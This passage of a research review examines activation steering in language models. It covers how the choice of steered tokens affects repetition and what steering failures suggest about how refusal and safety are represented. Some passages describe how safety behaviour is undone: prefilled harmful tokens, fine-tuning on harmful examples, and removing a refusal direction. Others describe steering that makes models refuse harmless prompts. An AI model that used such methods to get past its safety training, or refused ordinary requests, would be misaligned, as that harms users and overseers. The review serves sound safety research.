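The researchers also tried steering only the start of a text, similar to SafeDecoding's first-two-token rule. Steering a random half of the tokens increased fear in Llama's writing about twice as much as steering the first 32 tokens in half of the texts. But the 32-token method could steer far fewer tokens in total.

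In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same vector, strength and share of steered tokens, so the methods differed only in which tokens they steered.

Their main method is trajectory-aware, meaning that it takes account of the text so far. It measures how far each token falls short of a chosen level of alignment and keeps a running average over roughly the last five tokens. The probability of steering a token is

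p = p₀ + 1.0 × current shortfall + 0.2 × average shortfall

kept between 0 and 1, where p₀ sets the overall share of steered tokens. For example, suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current shortfall is 0.3. If recent tokens have also fallen short, by 0.5 on average, the probability is 50%. If they have exceeded the chosen level by 0.5, it is 30%.

The researchers applied a toxicity-reducing vector while Gemma 2 2B answered 200 ordinary instructions, using up to 256 tokens per answer. The table compares random gating with the trajectory-aware method.

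| Share of tokens steered | Method | Repeated 3-grams | Distinct 2-grams | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1% | 91% | 23.0 |
| 20% | Random | 2% | 88% | 25.6 |
| 20% | Trajectory-aware | 1% | 91% | 22.8 |
| 50% | Random | 4% | 81% | 30.2 |
| 50% | Trajectory-aware | 1% | 90% | 23.9 |
| 80% | Random | 9% | 70% | 39.9 |
| 80% | Trajectory-aware | 2% | 88% | 26.5 |
| 100% | Every token | 9% | 68% | 41.2 |

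Leaving a random 20% of tokens unsteered reduced repetition only slightly compared with steering all of them. Most of the extra repetition disappeared when the trajectory-aware method chose which 20% to leave unsteered, even though the steering strength was the same, so the choice of tokens mattered.

The pattern was the same in the other experiments. With 80% of tokens steered, random gating produced 8% repeated 3-grams and the trajectory-aware method produced 2% when reducing toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures were 11% and 4% when adding fear to Gemma's answers, and 10% and 3% when adding sadness to Llama's.

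Most of the benefit seems to come from steering the least aligned tokens, rather than from taking recent tokens into account. A simpler method based only on the current token produced 3% repeated 3-grams in the Gemma toxicity test with 80% of tokens steered. Steering the tokens where the model was most uncertain, a signal similar to that in entropy-based steering, helped less and produced 7%.

In a separate test that steered half of the tokens, the trajectory-aware method reduced the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.12 for random gating. Weaker steering therefore probably doesn't explain its lower repetition.

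However, Eshraghi and colleagues measured behaviour and repetition on different texts. They took the toxicity scores from continuations of at most 64 tokens, in which both methods had the same 2% of repeated 3-grams as the unsteered model. Short continuations leave little room for loops, but the prompts were also different, so length may not be the only reason repetition was low.

The researchers also used a repetition penalty throughout, rescaled steered activations to their original length, and capped how far activations could move along the steering direction. The penalty may have hidden some repetition. Because of the rescaling and the cap, the same steering strength may not always have produced the same amount of change inside the model.

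### Fading a refusal during the answer

Another way to avoid constant steering is to change its aim as the answer develops. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, start by steering mainly toward refusal, then shift toward explanations and safe alternatives. They use separate vectors for the two aims, with strengths that change as follows:

refusal strength = starting refusal strength × (1 − √(i/T))

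alternative strength = starting alternative strength × (1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the number of tokens written so far and T is the maximum length, 512. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 after 128 tokens and would reach zero at 512. Meanwhile, the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 2.0.

On two sets of 100 harmful requests, this schedule produced a refusal with a constructive alternative 96% and 80% of the time, compared with 83% and 53% for constant steering at the same average strengths. This suggests that the timing of steering matters.

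The match may not be exact, though. If the researchers averaged over all 512 tokens, the constant refusal strength would be 0.5, while the schedule's would average 1.0 in a 128-token answer. Stronger early steering toward refusal could therefore explain some of the difference.

When the software switched abruptly from steering only toward refusal in the first sentence to steering only toward alternatives afterwards, the model combined the two in just 11% and 12% of answers. This may be because many answers ended after a one-sentence refusal, before the second vector could have any effect.

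The model seems to move on from refusing well before the refusal vector fades. On average, its activations stopped pointing toward refusal after about 25 tokens, when the vector still had 78% of its starting strength. The text began to offer alternatives around the same point.

Answers that offered an alternative were also more likely to contain harmful information under the schedule, at 18.0% compared with 8.6% for unsteered Llama. But the schedule produced far more alternatives, so the share of all answers that offered a safe one still rose from 22.4% to 61.1%.

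Kwon and colleagues counted short, formulaic refusals across different answers, but did not count loops within a single answer. Their results support changing the direction of steering over time, but don't show that this reduces repetition.

### Rejecting broken passages

Problems can accumulate when a model keeps writing from its own text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation that used Llama-3.2-3B to continue Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. The model wrote passages of up to 150 tokens, each based on its previous ones, while steering moved the prose between calm and stormy in a planned sequence.

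Static steering used the setting that best matched the planned intensity. Adaptive steering generated passages with eight different settings and kept the passage that best matched the plan, so it chose between whole passages rather than individual tokens.

A language-model judge flagged 50% of unsteered passages as degenerate, compared with 65% under static steering and 58% under adaptive steering. Passages generated by asking for the right intensity in the prompt had the lowest rate, 44%, but followed the plan poorly. The 50% rate without steering shows how much of the problem came from the task itself.

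The "degenerate" category included repetition and garbled language, but also invented characters, scenes that left the ship and remarks the model made as an AI assistant. Incoherence, the category that included repetition, rose most under static steering.

Adaptive steering followed the plan more closely than static steering and produced fewer degenerate passages, so a weaker effect doesn't explain its advantage. But it had eight passages to choose from, while static steering had one.

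The researchers then tested how well the model recovered from bad text. The next passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. Detecting a degenerate passage and generating a replacement improved the results on contaminated text by 15%, and steering only after detecting a problem helped about as much. Steering constantly away from degeneracy gave results indistinguishable from no steering.

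Strengthening that constant push made the output worse. When the model started from degenerate text, the share of clean continuations was 83% without steering, 78% at the lowest strength and 10% at the highest. Stronger steering falsely appeared to work when measured by an automatic detector that read the model's activations. Moving activations away from those typical of broken text evidently didn't guarantee readable writing.

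Unlike steering, rejecting a passage removes bad text before the model can continue from it. When the model could see its last 100 passages, adding rejection to adaptive steering cut the rate of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three. The improvement lasted through runs of 8,464 passages. But the correlation between the text's intensity and the planned intensity fell from 0.96 to 0.79, partly because the detector rejected text that had drifted from the story and counted as calm.

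### Fewer tokens or a smaller push?

The table shows how well the main comparisons separate the choice of tokens from the total push and the behaviour achieved.

| Comparison | Total push matched? | Behaviour matched? | Repetition measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and target steering on Llama | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Uniform and mirror steering on Llama | No | No, mirror is weaker | Yes |
| Every token and a random half | No | Nearly, for toxicity on Llama | Yes, on Gemma |
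| Random and trajectory-aware | Yes, in strength and number of tokens | No, trajectory-aware is stronger | Yes |
| Constant and scheduled refusal | On average, over a full-length answer | No, scheduled gives more alternatives | No |
| Static and adaptive storm steering | No | No, adaptive follows the plan better | Only within a broader category |

Comparing random with trajectory-aware steering gives the best evidence that the choice of tokens affects repetition. Uniform and target steering come closest to matching in behaviour, but the smaller push could still explain the difference in repetition between them.

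Theory suggests that steering fewer tokens may be a poor way to reduce the damage. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, when steering is weak, the extra prediction error grows with the square of its strength. If the errors at different tokens add up, steering half of the tokens at full strength produces half the total error of steering them all at full strength. Steering every token at half strength applies the same total steering but produces only a quarter of the error.

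By this reasoning, random gating should do more damage than weaker constant steering with the same total push. Selective steering would have to make up for this by choosing tokens where the push is more useful or less harmful. Real models may behave differently because a change at one token affects later ones.

A direct test would compare steering a model toward refusal at every token, at random tokens, and only at tokens that look misaligned. Researchers would first adjust the steering strengths so that all three methods produced the same rate of proper refusals, then count loops and unfinished answers. They would then repeat the test, this time matching the total amount of steering instead. If targeted steering produced fewer failures in both tests, neither a weaker effect on refusals nor less total steering could explain its advantage.

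## What the failures show about how aligned behaviour is represented

Steering seems to cause less repetition when it acts only on the tokens that need it. This might reveal something about how a model represents aligned behaviour, meaning its tendency to be safe and honest. The three main arguments are that aligned behaviour lies in the opening words of an answer, that it is a single direction in activation space, and that it is a series of decisions that no fixed adjustment can make. But steering toward a verb tense or a language can also break the text, which is a difficulty for all three arguments because the failures may not be specific to aligned behaviour.

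### Is safety only in the opening words?

The argument from shallow alignment has four premises:

1. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.
2. Once an answer opens with a refusal, the model continues safely without help.
3. Steering the later tokens therefore adds no safety.
4. Steering the later tokens still damages the text.

If all four are true, steered answers loop because steering changes token probabilities at positions where there is no aligned behaviour left to strengthen.

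The best evidence for the first two premises comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

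They also fed harmful answers to the chat and base models and compared the next-token distributions at each position. The distributions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same words as the base model.

Another experiment tested whether preserving the model's behaviour at the start of an answer would keep the rest of the answer safe. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when the training strongly limited changes to the first five tokens.

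*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) lists three plausible reasons for this pattern: people usually put a refusal at the start of a reply, training methods discourage large departures from the original model, and early tokens strongly influence everything after them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it learned, by following gradients, which measure how much a small change in the weights would change a prediction. Suppose the base model already gives each later word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε. They proved that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than

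C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. If ε is 1%, the bound is 0.14C, and if ε is 0.01%, it is 0.014C. There is little left to learn about a word that the model already expects, so training mostly changes the words that start the refusal.

Real models are much less certain than this. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next word in a refusal rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50%. With ε at 50%, the bound is C, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't prove that later tokens stay unchanged.

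The first premise describes a common result of training, and different training can change it. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests. Many of the training responses began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After this training, the model differed from the base model much further into its answers. When an answer began with 40 harmful tokens, the model went on to give a harmful answer 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

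*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding. The effect of its safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Aligned behaviour in this model therefore extends beyond the first few tokens, but the fading suggests that safety training changes little after the decision.

Even in ordinary models, later tokens can carry information about safety that the answer doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model partway through a harmful answer can refuse to continue if the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted at that point. The model could evidently still detect the harm while it was continuing the text.

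The second premise fails when a model refuses and then complies, as sometimes happened with SafeDecoding. Lyu and colleagues also found that an answer can turn harmful after a long refusal. The test on base models measured only whether the answers were harmful, so a base model that repeated "I cannot" up to the length limit would presumably have passed.

The third premise is reasonable for stock refusals, because SafeDecoding gained little protection from steering more than two tokens. The premise is much weaker for honesty, because a model hiding a mistake could open with a true sentence and lie in the fifth. In the conversation tests, researchers steered for honesty and compassion throughout each answer.

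The fourth premise depends on how the later steering works. Eshraghi and colleagues kept repetition close to the unsteered level by steering the tokens that most needed it.

These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the argument, that if a conventionally trained model has already begun a refusal, pushing it further toward refusal probably adds little safety and may well cause repetition. None of these experiments counted loops while varying how long the steering lasted, so this version has yet to be tested directly.

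### Is refusal a single direction?

Steering with one vector makes most sense if aligned behaviour corresponds to one direction in activation space. The usual argument for this is that pushing activations along a certain direction makes a model refuse, while removing that direction suppresses refusals. This argument relies on the assumptions that a direction with this much control over refusal is how the model represents it, and that refusal is representative of aligned behaviour in general. On this view, repetitive text that does not stop shows only that the activations were pushed too far along the correct direction.

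Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested the first step on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They asked how many directions are needed to both produce and suppress a behaviour reliably. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions for each of two kinds of refusal. Safety refusal is a response to a harmful request. General refusal has some other cause, as when a model declines to compare nuclear fission with fusion because its instructions tell it to refuse everything.

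An answer counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was coherent. The judge marked an answer as invalid if, for example, it repeated nearly the same sentence at least four times. An endless apology would therefore have counted as a failure, which makes this judging method a better test than searching for refusal phrases.

One direction was enough to control safety refusal, and adding more brought little improvement. Several different directions worked about equally well. For general refusal, even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing them left most general refusals in place in Llama and changed the refusals in Qwen, but removing three or more also made Qwen's text less coherent. Wang and colleagues suggest that these directions may be entangled with more general abilities.

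The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of refusal. The safety directions came from activations at the end of a prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The general refusal directions came from the end of a completed answer, where activations may contain less information about the decision to refuse. General refusal in these tests also depended on following an instruction, which may involve other parts of the network.

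The second step, from control to representation, is weaker. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds a vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. The cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to 0.

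Even so, all 11 vectors had almost the same effect on the model's refusal rate at high strength. The table shows, for four of the vectors, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma-2-9B refused.

| Vector built from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety refusals | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
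| Questions that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At a strength of 30, the advice vector caused more than twice as many wrong refusals as the vector for incomplete requests. At a strength of 100, their refusal rates look similar mainly because a rate can't exceed 100%. A researcher who tested only the highest strength could easily mistake several directions for one.

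The vectors also produced different kinds of refusal. With the vector for questions that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in all 25 of its test refusals. With the advice vector, it cited safety or ethics in all 25. The styles were less distinct in a Llama model.

Despite these differences, Joad and colleagues found that the 11 kinds of refusal have many features in common. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many simpler features. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 of the 1,000 features most strongly associated with each kind of refusal were the same for all 11. Removing the main safety direction suppressed most safety refusals but left many of the others, so what the 11 kinds share can't be reduced to that one direction.

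Different vectors can also work through the same parts of a network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used three methods to make refusal vectors for two small models. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A refusal vector may therefore be one of several ways to activate a shared mechanism.

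The last inference, from refusal to aligned behaviour in general, has the least support. A single direction did not cover even every kind of refusal. Honesty and compassion also differ from refusal, because a model can express either while answering the question in full.

If a refusal vector captures only part of what a model uses to decline a request, applying the vector more strongly won't supply the rest. This could explain why strong steering produces the wording of a refusal without a sensible answer around it, but none of these experiments linked the number of directions to the number of loops.

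### Is steering a bias rather than a policy?

The third argument is an interpretation, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. It treats steering as a bias, meaning a fixed preference for certain words, and aligned behaviour as a policy, meaning a set of choices that depend on the situation. A well-behaved model has to decide whether to decline, what to say next and when to stop. The argument has three premises:

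1. A steering vector or a fixed logit offset pushes toward safe-sounding words whatever the user has asked and whatever the model has already written.
2. Aligned behaviour is a conditional policy.
3. When a bias is strong enough to override the model's own choices, it also overrides the choice to move on or stop.

The same increase in a logit can help in one place and do harm in another. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities that the model's next sentence is a stock apology. Adding 3 to the apology's logit multiplies its odds by about 20, and adding 6 multiplies them by about 400.

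| Situation | Unsteered | Logit +3 | Logit +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an answer to a disguised harmful request | 10% | 69% | 98% |
| Start of an answer to a harmless request | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| Just after an apology | 2% | 29% | 89% |

A good policy would make refusals more likely only when requests are harmful. A fixed push toward safety also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests and repeat apologies, so a setting that stops nearly all harmful answers causes these failures too.

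The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give the first premise some support. Attention uses scores, which set how much each earlier token counts, and values, which carry the information taken from it. When the researchers held all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, averaged over three models. It lost 64% when they held the values instead. So the vector worked mostly by changing the information that attention passes on, and depended little on changing which tokens the model attends to.

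Part of the steering vector's contribution to the attention values also points in the same direction regardless of the text. When the researchers converted this part into words, the results for some attention heads included "never", "forbidding" and "prohibition". This is close to what the bias argument predicts, although the researchers selected these words from longer lists and tested only refusal. It also fits the finding that words related to the target concept dominate at very high steering strengths.

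One steered reply from Joad and colleagues shows what such a bias might look like. It refuses in each of its first three sentences, in almost the same words. It then mentions a rule against sexually suggestive content, although the test questions were about stealing money and hitting someone. The reply has the vocabulary of a refusal but doesn't fit the request. This is a single chosen example, and the paper doesn't report how often such replies occurred.

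The first premise is wrong for methods that use a safety expert. The expert processes the whole text so far, so its effect on token probabilities can change after each token. For example, it can stop favouring an apology once the model has apologised. These methods take on the expert's policy, including any tendency to repeat.

Even a fixed vector can have effects that depend on the context, because later layers process it along with the text. When Cheng and colleagues removed the vector's direct effect on the parts of each layer outside attention, the steering effect fell by about 45%. They did not examine in detail what those parts do with the vector.

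The same bias can affect harmful and harmless requests differently, because the model's chances of apologising already differ between them. In the invented example, a push of +3 produces an apology 69% of the time for the harmful request and 17% for the harmless one. The 11 vectors could therefore be acting as a bias even though, at a strength of 10, they led Gemma to refuse 89% to 97% of harmful prompts but only 20% to 29% of harmless ones.

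The second premise may overestimate current models. If a base model becomes almost as safe as a safety-trained one when its answer starts with an apology, conventional safety training may add little more than a decision about how to start. The model's general knowledge of language could then produce the rest of the answer. Because that decision depends on the request, it is still a policy, though a simple one.

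The third premise doesn't explain why the output would loop instead of ending early or becoming a jumble of safe-sounding words. A repeated apology probably also requires the model's own tendency to copy.

To help distinguish a bias from a policy, researchers could measure how much a vector raises the logit of an apology at the start of an answer, after one apology, and after two. If the increase stays about the same, the vector is acting as a bias. If it shrinks after the first apology, the later layers are adjusting its effect to the text.

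### Steering toward other things also breaks text

All three arguments are inferences from broken text to the nature of aligned behaviour. These inferences work only if safety steering breaks text more often than other steering does, or in a different way. Otherwise, strong steering of any kind would explain the damage equally well.

Text also collapses when researchers steer toward a language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) counts "stuttering" as a failure when steering models toward a topic or a language, and finds that steering succeeded at only 20% to 40% of layers on average. In *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), two small models switched between English and Chinese or Spanish, but they consistently repeated themselves when steered at the final layer.

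Steering verb tense gives similar results. Klerings and colleagues counted an output as degenerate if it lacked a verb or was highly repetitive. When the models wrote their own sentences, steering at the best settings changed the tense without degeneration in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. But steering later tokens could still ruin a sentence. This resembles the damage in the shallow-alignment argument, although verb tense is unrelated to safety.

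*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports widespread incoherence from steering sentiment with vectors built from English words for positive and negative feelings. The incoherence appeared as the steering strength approached 1, particularly in Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2. The paper suggests that the vectors were too large in magnitude.

Steering away from safety can also produce repetitive text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model toward harmful behaviour. At high steering strengths, some of its output was nearly empty or consisted of repeated markers.

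Steering toward some traits breaks the text more often than steering toward others. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) steered seven models to imitate aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Experts then judged whether the answers resembled aphasia or were merely scrambled. They judged 37 of 90 answers to be scrambled when the target was Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting, but only 15 of 91 when it was Wernicke's, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense. Rates for two forms of the same disorder can therefore differ by more than a factor of two, so a high rate of broken text for refusal wouldn't by itself show that alignment is special.

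### The missing controls

A convincing test would need to add random vectors of the same size as the safety vector, at the same layer and tokens. If these caused loops at the same strength, the size of the added vector would be enough to explain the loops. However, most random vectors may move activations away from their natural range, which could exaggerate the damage. A useful second control would be the difference between the average activations on two random sets of ordinary text, scaled up to the size of the safety vector. This vector has no intended meaning, but it reflects differences found in real activations.

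Researchers should also compare refusal with unrelated traits, such as tense, language and mood, at strengths that are equally effective, for instance where each vector succeeds on 80% of prompts. Using the same strength for every trait would be unfair because some traits need stronger steering. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, the best strength was 5 for topics and 10 for languages.

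They could then compare the steering strength at which loops begin, perhaps defined as the point where 5% more answers loop than without steering. The table gives two invented sets of results, with strength measured as a fraction of the activation's length.

| Direction | Result A: works at | Result A: loops begin at | Result B: works at | Result B: loops begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
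| Verb tense | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Random | – | 0.30 | – | 0.50 |

In result A, loops begin at the same strength in every direction, and refusal has a narrower safe range only because it needs a stronger push, so we can't learn anything about alignment from the loops. In result B, refusal and tense need the same push, but refusal causes loops at half the strength that tense does. That would be evidence that something about refusal makes it more fragile.

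Researchers should report the spread across prompts as well as the average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a vector had a strong effect on some prompts but no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. The average point at which looping starts could therefore hide a group of prompts that begin to loop much earlier.

Srivastav ran part of this test by comparing language vectors with random directions of the same size. At one layer of a Qwen model, the language vector made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions. This shows that the switch depends on the direction, but the experiment measured language rather than repetition. In the smaller Llama model, random directions also caused some drift between languages at late layers.

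Joad and colleagues found that control vectors made from randomly chosen features changed refusal much less, and less consistently, than the real vectors did. They did not report whether the control vectors made the text less coherent.

Pletenev measured text quality when comparing random directions with a push toward formal language. The results suggest that a meaningful vector can be safer than a random one of the same size, but the comparison did not include refusal.

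Experiments on refusal also need a separate control, because refusals often contain stock phrases such as apologies. Researchers could build a vector that makes a model open with a harmless stock phrase, such as "What a great question!", and match it to a refusal vector in size and success rate. If the model got stuck repeating the compliment as often as the apology, the likely cause would be the stock phrase rather than the model's representation of safety.
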